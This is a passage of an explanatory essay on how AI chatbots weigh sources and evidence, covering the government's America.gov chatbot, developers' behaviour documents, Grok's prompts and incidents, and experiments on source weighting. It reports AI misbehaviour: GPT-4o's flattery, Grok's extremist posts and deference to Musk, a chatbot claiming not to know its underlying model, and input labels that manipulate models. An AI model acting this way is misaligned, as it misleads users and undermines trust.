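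In October, Kennedy's department, HHS (2026), announced more research into vaccine injuries, better reporting and more care for patients. Kennedy said officials must listen to families, "not dismiss or gaslight them". Defend Public Health's *RFK Jr. Has a Plan to Fake “Proofs” of Vaccine Harm* (2026) accuses him of trying to manufacture data to justify policies he already wants. KFF's *Rules Governing Human Oversight of AI in Health Care* (2026) reports that some medical organisations have also questioned how the public may perceive the initiative.

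Reports from families can be valuable because they give researchers something to test. In 1999, doctors' reports of bowel obstructions in babies led the CDC to suspend a new rotavirus vaccine, and later studies confirmed a risk of roughly 1 in 10,000. Researchers have also tested the suspected link between MMR and autism many times, and have not confirmed it.

### America.gov

On 29 September 2026, the White House launched America.gov, a chatbot advertised as giving "simple answers only from official government sources". Its developers built it with help from Google's Gemini and SpaceXAI's Grok, according to *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies* (Legum, 2026). The government therefore controls the retrieval index and the instructions, while private companies supplied much of the underlying technology.

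For the CBS News article *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*, the physician Gounder asked the chatbot 37 questions about autism, vaccines and other health subjects, and found that it got some right and some wrong. Its health answers cited agencies that Kennedy runs, including the CDC, so the people who changed the autism page can also change what the chatbot finds. On launch day, Kennedy told a summit that AI could give patients a second opinion "much better informed than any doctor in the country" and free them from "medical tyranny". A chatbot limited to his own agencies' pages is a poor example of such a second opinion.

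But official sources sometimes contradicted the administration. Trump claimed that the country was "requiring 72 jabs" for children. America.gov answered that the CDC issues guidance to clinicians and does not require 72 shots, and that combination vaccines reduce the number of injections. It also contradicted him on grocery prices, citing official data, and told users that federal assessments had found no fraud large enough to change the result of the 2020 election.

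The chatbot soon stopped giving some of these answers. Legum reports that it answered a question about grocery prices on Tuesday morning, refused it that afternoon, and was answering similar questions again by evening. New Vision's *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026) reports that on Wednesday the chatbot declined to discuss fraud in the 2020 election but still rejected Trump's claim about record inflation. Lotz's *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020* (2026) found that some users got answers to political questions while others got refusals.

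Legum calls this censorship. The timing makes that plausible, but chatbots also give different answers to the same question by chance. The White House said only that it would keep updating America.gov to provide "the most accurate and reliable federal information". Without a public log of changes to the instructions and the index, outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

The answers about prices suggest that an advisor should judge each official source by how it reaches its conclusions, rather than trust or distrust official sources as a group. The Bureau of Labor Statistics calculates inflation by a published method that stays the same whichever party governs, whereas the autism page changed because a minister ordered it. An advisor therefore has much better reason to rely on the Bureau's figures.

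### Commercial chatbots

Commercial chatbots can draw on many more sources, and the same model might give a parent three different answers about vaccines and autism depending on how it uses them. If it relies on its training, it will mostly have learned from decades of text that rejects a link. If it searches the web, it may find the new CDC page first. A company could also instruct it to follow CDC advice, perhaps in an instruction written years before the change.

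The best way to find out would be to ask several models the same question with web search on and off, using versions from before and after the change. An audit in *BMJ Open* offers a partial baseline. In February 2025, researchers asked five chatbots 50 questions each, and about half of the answers were problematic, according to CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*. Vaccines were among the best subjects, with 22% of answers problematic (11 of 50), as epocrates reports. The researchers based some questions on common misinformation, so ordinary questions might have produced fewer errors. Developers have also released much stronger models since then.

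The blog post *CDC Autism and Vaccines Webpage*, written after the change with research help from Claude, concluded that the old wording was accurate and the new wording contradicted decades of research. This one informal example shows that a model's help need not lead to the CDC's new position, but the blogger chose the questions and may have edited the answers.

A good answer to a parent would say that large studies have found no link, and would give the Danish figures if asked. It would also say that the CDC now says otherwise and explain why most experts disagree. If the advisor left that out, a parent who later found the CDC's page might conclude that the advisor had hidden it. Claude's constitution explicitly allows conclusions that conflict with the positions of official bodies, but other developers' rules may differ.

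### Influence through government contracts

The US government can also influence models it doesn't run, by deciding which ones to buy. In July 2025, Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", telling agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity", and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, "ideological neutrality", bars developers from intentionally building partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

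The White House budget office issued guidance on 11 December 2025, three weeks after the CDC changed its page. The guidance required agencies to add the principles to new contracts for language models, and to existing ones where feasible. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures. Developers must supply basic documents about the model and its acceptable uses, and give users a way to report answers that break the principles. If a developer breaks the terms and fails to fix the problem, the agency can end the contract and charge the developer for removing the model.

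The principles sound reasonable, and a model that followed them would describe the vaccine studies accurately. But the order doesn't settle who decides what is true. An official could argue that a model breaks the first principle by stating that vaccines do not cause autism, since the CDC says studies have not ruled it out. The developer could cite the same principle's reference to scientific inquiry in its defence, but it would be arguing with its customer and might prefer to soften the answer. Outsiders would struggle to detect this, because it could happen without any official asking for it.

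This power has limits. The order covers what agencies buy, not what companies offer the public, and it directs the budget office to give developers latitude in how they comply. A company can show compliance by disclosing its instructions or evaluations without handing over the model. It could also sell the government a separate version, but separate versions cost money to maintain, so a condition in a large federal contract may affect the answers everyone gets. A future president could keep the order and interpret "truth-seeking" differently.

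### The case for public authority

There are good arguments for giving public bodies a role in deciding which sources an AI advisor relies on. Voters can remove a government but not the head of an AI company. Public agencies can also collect data that nobody else can, such as that in Denmark's registers. In an outbreak, conflicting advice from different chatbots could lead to deaths, and a health agency is the obvious body to coordinate that advice.

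Some Americans want medical societies to permanently take over the work of federal vaccine committees. Higgins (2026) discusses this proposal with the vaccine policy expert Kelly Moore in *There's No Substitute*. Societies can publish good advice, and Scott, in *The CDC Rewrites Its Guidance on Vaccines and Autism*, already directs parents to the American Academy of Pediatrics. But they can't replace everything the government does. For example, the federal programme that provides free vaccines to about half of American children relies on the votes of an official committee.

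People and institutions can also challenge a public authority. According to headlines collected by Viral Truths, a federal court blocked Kennedy's appointees to that committee, more than a dozen states have sued over his vaccine decisions, and members of Congress have questioned the CDC's director. Nobody has comparable means of challenging a private developer's choice of sources.

The argument against this is that these checks are slow. Pezzulo found the new wording still at the top of the CDC's page in July 2026, eight months after the change, and the government was still appealing the court's decision in October. In the meantime, one official's view can reach everyone who relies on the agency. If AI advisors had to follow the CDC, parents would also lose an easy way to discover that other experts disagree. Government control also doesn't ensure competence. Kennedy's department had earlier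 launched a nutrition chatbot that gave dangerous advice, as 404 Media's *RFK Jr's Nutrition Chatbot Recommends Best Foods to Insert Into Your Rectum* reports.

The arguments for public authority are strongest when a government collects data, publishes methods and runs services, and weakest when a minister gets to settle a factual question. A government could reasonably require AI advisors to show its current advice, clearly labelled, next to the evidence. It could also require developers to disclose which sources they favour, and it could publish the same information about its own chatbot. None of these measures would require an AI advisor to understate the strength of the evidence on vaccines and autism to parents.

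## What OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI tell their models about evidence

Some developers publish part of what they tell their models about sources. OpenAI has a behaviour document called the Model Spec, and Anthropic has one called Claude's constitution. xAI has released the system prompts (standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation) for its chatbot Grok. *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers around the world have begun to publish behaviour documents, with little independent guidance on how to write them.

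These texts give mostly general guidance on evidence. The companies want their models to be accurate, balanced and honest about uncertainty, but they say little about what to do when a trial, an official statement and patients' accounts conflict.

### Facts in OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's (2025) Model Spec of 27 October 2025 deals with facts under the heading "Assume an objective point of view". On factual questions, models should give "evidence-based information from reliable sources" and emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support. On moral questions, they should generally describe the main views without taking a side, except where fundamental human rights are at stake. When a topic has several perspectives, models should give each one attention in proportion to how widely it is accepted and how well the evidence supports it.

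Acceptance and evidential support usually go together, but in several of the disputes above they did not. In the 1970s, government scientists accepted that bowheads kept to open water in spring, while the hunters had good evidence that the whales did not. OpenAI does not explain whether acceptance or evidence should count for more in such a case, or whose acceptance matters. On vaccines and autism, a model might give the CDC's new position very little attention or quite a lot, depending on whether acceptance means acceptance by researchers or by US officials.

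OpenAI does not define "reliable" either, and one of its own examples shows how much room this leaves for interpretation. A user asks for the population of Paraguay. The approved answer, found by web search, is about 6.97 million, a figure from Worldometer, a statistics website that reworks United Nations data. The disapproved answer is 6.11 million, from the 2022 national census, which OpenAI says is probably out of date. But for that to explain the gap, the population would have had to grow by 14% in under three years. Most of the gap must come from the methods, since a census counts people and Worldometer's figure is a projection. A careful answer would mention both figures.

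OpenAI ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. When a model should hedge also depends on how much worse each outcome is than the one before, which the ranking doesn't specify. Suppose hedging makes a right answer 1 point less useful and a wrong answer 4 points less harmful. Hedging is then worthwhile whenever the answer has less than an 80% chance of being right. If a confident mistake could injure someone, so that hedging makes a wrong answer 19 points less harmful, the threshold rises to 95%. OpenAI's instruction to express more uncertainty when the stakes are high follows the same logic.

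By default, models should express uncertainty in everyday phrases such as "I think" or "It might be", and avoid percentages unless the user or developer asks for them. Most people probably find these phrases easier to read. But the phrases recreate the problem Sherman Kent found at the CIA, because a patient who reads "I think this is safe" can't tell how sure the model is.

### Who can change OpenAI's defaults

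Every rule in the Model Spec has a level of authority, which determines who can override it.

| Level | Who can override it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Root | Nobody | Avoid contributing to catastrophic risks |
| System | OpenAI | Adjustments for a particular product or for the user's age |
| Developer | OpenAI, and developers for their own products | Instructions from a company that builds an app on the model |
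| User | Also users, if they do so explicitly | Assume an objective point of view; do not lie; avoid factual errors |
| Guideline | Also users, even by implication | Express uncertainty |

The rule about objectivity is at the user level, so a developer can override it. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer instructs the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action. The model does so without mentioning the instruction, and OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know about it. The rule against lying is at the same level. In another example, a developer doesn't want people to know that its chatbot runs on GPT-4, and the chatbot correctly follows the developer's instructions by claiming not to be sure.

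Developers who mislead people may break OpenAI's usage policies and face action against their accounts, but this safeguard depends on OpenAI finding out.

OpenAI commits to never letting customisation in its own consumer products, including ChatGPT, override any principle above the guideline level, except to comply with local law. It also tells the model not to let third parties introduce biases or omissions that could stop users from forming informed opinions. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI pledges not to use system messages to compromise objectivity in ChatGPT. But expressing uncertainty is only a guideline, so the commitment on customisation does not protect it. The exception for local law could also matter a great deal in a country that restricted what chatbots may tell people about vaccines.

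OpenAI encourages the administrators of organisations' ChatGPT accounts to follow the same principles but does not require it. A hospital may have good reasons to tell ChatGPT to put the hospital's protocols first, but a doctor who didn't know about the instruction could mistake a local rule for the state of the evidence.

Users can change the defaults. If someone complains about hearing both sides, the model may agree to frame things from that person's perspective for the rest of the conversation. The facts are supposed to stay the same, because OpenAI also tells models that the factual parts of an answer should not depend on how someone phrases the question. In practice, framing and facts are hard to separate. A user who asks to hear only the case for graded exercise could get an answer in which every sentence is true and still misunderstand the evidence.

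### The 2026 revisions

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that a revision on 18 August 2026 clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. The difference matters for contested evidence. Suppose a parent asks which vaccines to skip, saying that the Danish studies showed that MMR causes autism. That premise is false, since the studies found no link. Another parent asks the same question, saying that a particular vaccine given in the first months of life causes autism. That premise is unsupported. Researchers have not tested every infant vaccine separately, but they have no good evidence that any of them causes autism.

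A good answer would correct the first parent and explain to the second what researchers have and haven't studied. But a model needs a standard for what counts as support before it can recognise an unsupported premise. A model that treated the CDC's new page as strong evidence might not challenge the second parent's premise.

OpenAI published a larger revision on 29 October. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists the values as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says the company made the change because models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover.

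*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the new Model Spec with an older version and finds them similar in practice. The order of authority is fundamentally the same, and users can still explicitly override user-level principles. Mowshowitz's main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so a model learns little from them about difficult cases. The older examples about facts had the same weakness. In the most detailed one, a user thinks the Earth is flat, and every kind of evidence agrees that it isn't.

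The most relevant addition for evidence may be a default to follow social and professional norms, which OpenAI places under "care". A model could take this to mean grading the evidence as a guideline panel would when asked about a drug, and separating probability from confidence, as intelligence analysts are supposed to, when asked about a secret weapons programme. That would bring OpenAI closer to relying on domain norms, but it would not help much when a profession is divided, as doctors were over the guideline on chronic fatigue syndrome.

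### Claude's constitution

Anthropic published Claude's constitution in January 2026. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action. Its central idea about evidence is calibration, meaning that Claude's confidence in a claim should match the evidence and reasoning behind it. Anthropic wants this even when the result is "in tension with the positions of official scientific or government bodies", and says that seeking the truth can take the courage to disagree with experts.

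OpenAI's section on objectivity has no such sentence, but the two approaches would often lead to the same answer. After the CDC changed its page, a model that emphasised the position with the strongest scientific support would have kept telling parents that large studies found no link between MMR and autism. Anthropic's wording mainly helps when a model might otherwise treat the official position itself as the strongest evidence.

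The value of letting Claude disagree with official bodies depends on how well it judges when to do so. Suppose a model's reading of the evidence conflicts with an official body's on 100 questions, and the official body is right on 80 of them. The model would get 80 right by always deferring and 20 by always following its own reading. If it could identify 15 of the 20 official mistakes while wrongly rejecting 5 correct positions, it would get 90 right. To do that, it would need to detect signs that an official position may be wrong, such as an agency changing its position without a major new study to support the change.

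Calibration also leaves open how to weigh evidence. Suppose it rains on 30 days out of 100. A forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but of little use. Another says "80%" on 30 mornings, and it rains on 24 of them, then says "9%" on the other 70, and it rains on 6. The second forecaster is about as well calibrated but far more informative, because they know better which clouds bring rain. An AI advisor also needs to know which evidence separates true claims from false ones. Calibration is also much harder to check on questions such as the origin of COVID-19, where nobody knows the answer.

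On contested political questions, Anthropic asks Claude to offer balanced information and generally keep its opinions to itself, partly because Claude talks to so many people that it could make their views more alike. But where the evidence is clear, Claude should say so plainly, even if some people dislike it. Anthropic's example is that the Earth is round, so both companies illustrate their factual standards with a question that no serious source disputes.

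Anthropic also lets Claude answer within a framework without endorsing it. If someone asks what a tarot card means, Claude can explain the meaning without discussing whether tarot predicts anything, because the context makes the framework clear and the person can always ask what Claude thinks of tarot. Claude could explain what *mauri* means in the Māori knowledge tradition in the same way. This approach is less suited to the hunters' claim that whales migrate under the ice, because that was a factual claim, and presenting it only as the hunters' belief would have understated the evidence for it.

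Anthropic wants its models to take more care with alternative medicine, where answering within the practice's own framework could hurt someone. A parent who asks which homeopathic remedy suits an ear infection might put off seeing a doctor. Anthropic bases this extra caution mainly on avoiding harm and less on honesty. That distinction is sensible, since a model could accurately describe what homeopaths recommend and still lead to a child going untreated.

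Anthropic comes closest to ranking sources in its advice about material that Claude finds while working. Anthropic says Claude can reasonably trust a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence of a fault, but should be sceptical of low-quality or unreliable websites. It doesn't define a low-quality website or rank trials, official statements and personal experience against one another.

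Businesses that build products on Claude can change some of its defaults, including the default of giving balanced answers. They have less control over honesty than developers who use OpenAI's models, because Anthropic tells Claude basically never to lie to or actively deceive anyone it interacts with. A business can still restrict the subjects Claude will discuss, so a user may get honest answers that leave out something important.

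### Grok's prompts

xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts in May 2025, after the chatbot had repeatedly brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated posts on X, the social network. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt. Publishing prompts has an advantage over publishing a behaviour document, because outsiders can read the words the model actually receives and see when they change. But prompts don't reveal what a model learned in training, or how the company selects the posts and web pages it reads.

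The prompt xAI released that month described Grok as extremely sceptical and told it not to "blindly defer to mainstream authority or media". In early July, xAI added more specific instructions. For current events, subjective claims and statistics, Grok was to look for diverse sources representing all parties and to assume, without telling the user, that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased. xAI also told it not to avoid politically incorrect claims that were "well substantiated".

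Looking for sources on all sides is good advice, and news outlets do have biases, but how a bias should affect a report's weight depends on its direction. Suppose an outlet that dislikes a politician would publish an accusation 80% of the time if it were true and 40% of the time if it were false. The likelihood ratio is 2. A friendly outlet might publish the same accusation 30% of the time if it were true and 2% of the time if it were false, for a ratio of 15. A model that distrusts all media would miss that the friendly outlet's report is much stronger evidence. Keeping the assumption of media bias from users also makes it harder for them to notice and question it.

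On 8 July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic messages on X, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted the line about politically incorrect claims the same day. It later blamed a different change, in code separate from the language model, which had been active for 16 hours. xAI said this change added instructions to match the tone of posts and not to worry about offending people, which led Grok to echo users' extremist views. Outsiders can't easily separate the effects of the two changes, because xAI made them at around the same time. On xAI's account, though, strangers' posts influenced Grok's answers far more than their reliability justified.

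Another problem appeared within days. When people asked Grok 4 for its opinion on controversial subjects, it sometimes searched for what Elon Musk, who controls xAI, had said about them. According to the company, the model had reasoned that it had no opinions of its own and should find out what xAI or Musk thought. xAI then told Grok to base its answers on independent analysis, not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. Nobody appears to have instructed the model to treat Musk as an authority, so a model can come to favor a source without any written rule.

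### Grokipedia and Wikipedia's source list

In October 2025, xAI launched Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia written by Grok, with about 885,000 articles. Its citations show which sources Grok relies on when it writes at length. *What did Elon change?* (Triedman and Mantzarlis, 2025) compared nearly all the articles with Wikipedia's. Much of the text was very similar, but the citations often differed. Articles that were not openly adapted from Wikipedia were 3.2 times as likely as Wikipedia's to cite a source that Wikipedia's editors consider generally unreliable, and 13 times as likely to cite one they have blacklisted. Grokipedia cited the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront 42 times and the conspiracy site Infowars 34 times.

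Using Wikipedia's ratings to judge a rival is partly circular, since Wikipedia's editors avoid the sources they have rated badly. Triedman and Mantzarlis therefore also used quality scores from outside researchers, and again found many more low-quality sources in Grokipedia than in Wikipedia. An article can cite a source without accepting its claims, and an article about Stormfront may have good reason to cite it. Still, Infowars is unlikely to meet any reasonable definition of "well substantiated" often.

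Wikipedia has rules that resemble OpenAI's. Its articles should represent significant views in proportion to their prominence in reliable sources. Unlike OpenAI, Wikipedia's editors have spent years working out in public what "reliable" means. They discuss a source on an open noticeboard, and someone then summarises the consensus. A list of frequently discussed sources records the results and links to the arguments. The main ratings are generally reliable, no consensus, generally unreliable and deprecated. Editors should normally avoid deprecated sources, such as the *Daily Mail*, a British newspaper they deprecated in 2017.

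Wikipedia's ratings of sources can depend on the subject. Its editors consider the magazine *Rolling Stone* generally reliable on music and film, but generally unreliable on politics and sensitive social issues since 2011. For medical claims, a separate guideline favours systematic reviews and the guidelines of major medical bodies over single studies and news reports. Anyone can look up why a source has its rating and ask editors to reconsider.

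Larry Sanger, a Wikipedia co-founder who later became a critic of the site, argued in 2025 that it should abolish its source blacklists because they exclude conservative outlets. The volunteer editors who rate sources may not represent readers, so his concern deserves an answer, but critics can at least examine the reasons for each rating. The list would also be limited under any editors, because it rates publishers rather than individual claims, and a poor newspaper sometimes gets an important story right.

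One company's choice of sources can affect another company's product. In January 2026, *The Guardian* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had cited xAI's Grokipedia nine times in tests with more than a dozen questions. The model tended to cite it on obscure subjects and not on well-known falsehoods. OpenAI said its web search drew on a broad range of public sources and viewpoints. That may be a reasonable aim, but an encyclopedia written by another language model adds little independent evidence, and users have few other ways to notice an error on an obscure subject.

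### How developers measure compliance

A written rule matters only if the model follows it. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes the October 2026 version of the Model Spec, in which OpenAI acknowledges that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". Anthropic also acknowledges that its training methods are imperfect and that Claude may not fit the constitution in every respect.

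Training can work against a written rule. In April 2025, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering, although the Model Spec discouraged flattery. OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, according to *SpecEval* (2025). People tend to approve of answers that agree with them, so the ratings rewarded flattery. Ratings could also discourage accurate answers about evidence, since a user who believes that a treatment injured them may give a thumbs-down to an accurate account of a trial.

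*SpecEval* also describes an outside test of 16 models from six developers. The researchers split the developers' documents into more than 100 statements about behaviour, generated prompts to test each one, and had the developers' own models judge whether the answers complied. This is a fairly low bar, since a company's model should at least satisfy the company's rules when the company's own model is the judge. The researchers still found compliance gaps of up to 20%.

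In February 2025, OpenAI released some of its own evaluation prompts and reported early signs that newer models followed the Model Spec better. In March 2026, it published a larger set of tests, Model Spec Evals. These tests work best for rules with clear violations, such as inventing a citation. If the rule is to use reliable sources, the judge has to decide which sources are reliable. A judge that learned the same source preferences as the model could then give high marks to answers that share its mistakes.

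Judges also disagree with each other. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) used three models from different companies to judge whether answers followed OpenAI's document. The judges agreed only moderately, partly because they interpreted the same wording differently. More precise wording about sources would probably help human readers as well as automated judges.

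In November 2025, Anthropic measured political even-handedness using 1,350 pairs of prompts that made similar requests from opposing political positions. Grok 4 scored 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95%, and GPT-5 scored 89%. Grok and Claude did almost equally well despite very different instructions about the media. But the test measures whether a model treats both sides alike, so a model that cited poor sources for both could do well. Anthropic designed the test and used one of its own models as the main judge. All these models are now out of date.

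To measure how well a model follows rules about evidence, testers would need questions where sources conflict and where experts have agreed in advance how much each source should count. Testers could take some from the history of the bowhead count or the heart-rhythm drugs, if the model had to answer using only what people knew at the time.

### Whom the developers consulted

OpenAI and Anthropic have both asked members of the public how their models should behave. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The organisers turned statements with broad support into a "public constitution", trained a small model on it, and compared that model with one trained on Anthropic's own principles.

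The two sets of principles shared about half their ideas. The public's set put more emphasis on objectivity, and one of its principles favoured balanced information that reflects all sides of a situation. The model trained on the public's principles showed less bias on a test of social stereotypes and did about as well on language and mathematics.

The exercise had a small effect on Anthropic's products. When the company released Claude 3 in 2024, it reported adding a principle, based on the exercise, about being understanding of and accessible to people with disabilities. It did not report adopting the public's principle about presenting all sides. Taken literally, that principle could require an AI advisor to give the claim that vaccines are linked to autism as much room as the studies that found no link. For the 2026 constitution, Anthropic sought comments from outside experts and earlier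 Claude models.

In August 2025, OpenAI reported on a similar project, collective alignment. More than 1,000 people from several countries ranked possible answers to questions involving values and explained their choices. OpenAI compared these rankings with what the Model Spec implied, found that they mostly agreed, and considered changes where they did not. In its release notes for the September 2025 version, OpenAI attributes several improvements to this public input but describes them only in general terms.

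Neither exercise focused on which kinds of evidence to trust. The public is better placed to decide what it wants from an advisor than to judge how reliable each kind of study is, just as patients are better placed to say which outcomes of a treatment matter to them. For example, people could say whether they want to see the official advice even when the model disagrees with it, or how many unnecessary warnings they would accept to avoid one confident mistake. Their response to the second question would supply the numbers missing from OpenAI's ranking of right, hedged and wrong answers.

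## Experiments on which evidence moves language models

Developers' tests mostly check whether an answer breaks a rule, so they show little about which evidence led to the answer. To find that out, researchers ask a model the same question repeatedly, changing one feature of the evidence to see whether the answer changes. In an early example from 2024, Alexander Wan and colleagues gave models web pages that disagreed about contentious questions. The models mostly followed the pages most relevant to the question and largely ignored features that people care about, such as scientific references. The study looked at the content and style of the pages but not at who had written them. Newer experiments vary who is speaking, how often that speaker has been right, and whether several reports come from one observation.

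### Swapping track records

Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, tested 13 models on 500 fictional cases. In one, the model has to decide whether a reference binder is in the upper or the lower cabinet at 2pm. A trusted record gives its location at 10am. Two observers disagree about where it was later. The model also learns that, in eight earlier cases that have since been checked, one observer was right seven times and the other four times.

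The researchers ask the model which observer has the better record and, in a separate conversation, which cabinet the evidence supports. They then swap the two track records and leave everything else the same. A model that relies on track records should switch to the other cabinet after the swap. The effect of the swap is 100 percentage points if the model does this in every case, and 0 if the swap makes no difference to its choices.

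With two possible answers, an observer who is right half the time is no better than guessing. An observer who is right seven times in eight is seven times as likely to name the upper cabinet if the binder is there as if it isn't, a likelihood ratio of 7. Someone who started at even odds would be about 88% sure that the better observer was right, and so would change their answer after the swap.

The table shows how seven of the models responded on the 300 most closely matched cases. All effects are in percentage points.

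| Model | Identified the better record | Track records swapped | Second report from a separate observation | Report about a later time | Order of the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 | 42 | 100 | 0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73 | 35 | 58 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33 | 27 | 25 | −2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6 | 75 | 68 | −14 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 99.7% | 4 | 26 | 70 | −28 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.2% | 1 | 59 | 52 | −44 |
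| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0 | 20 | 44 | −8 |

GPT-6 Sol changed its answer every time and Qwen3.8-27B never did, although both could nearly always name the observer with the better record. Testing only whether models can identify reliable sources would not have revealed this difference.

A model may be right to ignore the swap. Suppose it assigns a 95% probability to the binder still being where the 10am record put it. A contrary report with a ratio of 7 would lower that to 73%, and the model would still choose the same cabinet. Zhang and colleagues therefore don't treat either choice as correct. GPT-6 Sol's perfect score is hard to interpret because the study used only one pair of unequal records. A model that always chose the better observer's record, even if the two records were almost identical, would get the same score.

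Recognition was also less reliable than the table suggests. When both observers had been right seven times in eight, GPT-5.4 recognized in only 4% of cases that their records were equal, Claude Opus 4.7 in 32%, and GPT-6 Sol in 99%.

### Independence, time and order

The fourth column of the table shows results for cases where two messengers support the same claim, either by passing on one observer's record or by carrying records from two separate observations. GPT-5.4, which hardly used track records, responded more strongly to this difference than any other model. GPT-6 Sol's response depended heavily on the set-up. In another set of cases, whether the records were independent changed its choices by less than 1 point.

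Mere repetition also affected some models. When one messenger gave the same report twice, Claude Opus 4.7 shifted 17 points towards the claim, while GPT-6 Sol shifted 23 points away from it, as if repetition made the claim more suspicious.

To test the effect of time, the researchers used a report that contradicted the 10am record and described conditions at either 8am or noon. A report about 8am is weak evidence about 2pm, because the 10am record is more recent. GPT-6 Sol distinguished the 8am and noon reports almost perfectly. Several Qwen models also distinguished them, but favoured whatever they read last. For Qwen3.5-27B, the order of the text mattered nearly as much as the order of events. An AI advisor with this bias could give different answers depending on how a search engine sorted the results.

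These differences mostly disappeared when a trusted record gave the binder's location at 2pm, with all seven models choosing correctly at least 96% of the time. Benchmarks of questions with clear answers would therefore tend to make the models look alike.

### Adding a written principle

The researchers also tried to change how three Qwen models weighed evidence without giving them new facts. They restated the facts just before the question, then arranged the same facts in a ledger, and finally added a general principle to the ledger. Under this principle, the model should consider each source's past reliability, the quality and independence of the evidence, and when the events happened. It should not treat repeated reports of the same evidence as independent, or let the order of the text settle the matter. The table shows how the effect of swapping track records changed across all 500 cases.

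| Model | Original text | Facts restated | Facts in a ledger | Ledger and principle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1 | 26 | 25 | 64 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 5 | 14 | 18 | 65 |

The principle had a large effect on the two bigger models, which could already identify who had the better record. Qwen3.5-9B still did not respond to track records, but its response to separate observations rose from 36 to 58 points. As a side effect, the principle made Qwen3.5-27B 12 points less responsive to when events happened.

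Adding irrelevant text about as long as the ledger cut Qwen3.5-27B's order effect from 42 points to 16. Researchers who tested only the ledger might have credited all of that improvement to better organisation. The results suggest that written guidance like that in behaviour documents can change how a model weighs evidence, but a developer would need to test it on each model. The researchers tested only Qwen models, so the study doesn't show whether such guidance would work on GPT-6 Sol or Claude.

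### Which kinds of source models prefer

A model rarely has information as clear as an observer's track record. More often, it has only the name of a source, such as a newspaper or a government agency. Schuster and colleagues tested how 13 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, respond to such names. They invented people, buildings and events so that the models could not know the answers from training. Each question came with two tables that disagreed about one fact, such as a person's date of birth.

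The researchers measured each model's probabilities for the two answers without naming any sources, then attributed the tables to different sources and measured again. Suppose a model first gives each date a 50% probability, then gives one date 58% when its table is attributed to a government register and the other table to a social media user. The model's preference for the register is then 8 percentage points. They also presented every pair of tables in both orders to cancel out any preference based on order.

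The models ranked sources in largely the same order. They preferred government agencies to newspapers, and 11 of the 13 preferred both to private individuals and social media users. They also preferred newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers. Academic titles, age and gender had only weak effects.

Asking the models directly which source was more credible gave somewhat different results. In 139 of 195 comparisons, the stated preference favored the same source as in the experiment, but more strongly. In 38, the model significantly preferred one source when asked and the other when it had to choose between facts. Developers therefore can't rely on a model's stated preferences to tell which sources influence it.

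Schuster and colleagues say that no ranking is perfect for every context, though the models' order may be a sensible default for a date of birth. They note that outside interests can capture institutions, and that people with little power are sometimes more credible than an official body. The models' order would have favoured the government over the whale hunters in 1977. The study also made the models choose between two equally plausible facts, when the best answer was usually that nobody could tell. When the researchers added that answer as an option, most models still gave it little probability.

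### Experts, friends and a dog

Language models increasingly read answers from other AI systems as well as from people. In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) gave four models yes-or-no questions and told them that up to nine friends, experts or other language models had all given the same answer. A coin toss determined whether that answer was right. The table shows how often the models followed a wrong answer from a group of nine.

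| Task | Nine human experts | Nine other language models |
|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 37% | 16% |
| Reasoning in several steps | 39% | 16% |
| Moral judgement | 64% | 39% |

Friends had about as much influence as other language models. In a second experiment, one person and one language model disagreed. The models rarely changed their original answers, but when they did, they sided with a human expert in 81% to 95% of cases, depending on the task. When the person was a friend, the models sided with the other language model more than half the time.

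Some of this deference is reasonable, because the models were not told that the experts were right only half the time, and real experts usually do better. It is harder to defend on reading comprehension, where the models had the passage and scored about 88% to 90% without help. The label "expert" was also just a word in the prompt. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a claimed source changes how much weight models give to evidence even when nothing in the text confirms the source, so anyone who can write to a model's input can use the label to influence how the model weighs a claim. It also reports that models are most likely to adopt a wrong answer that they already treated as plausible.

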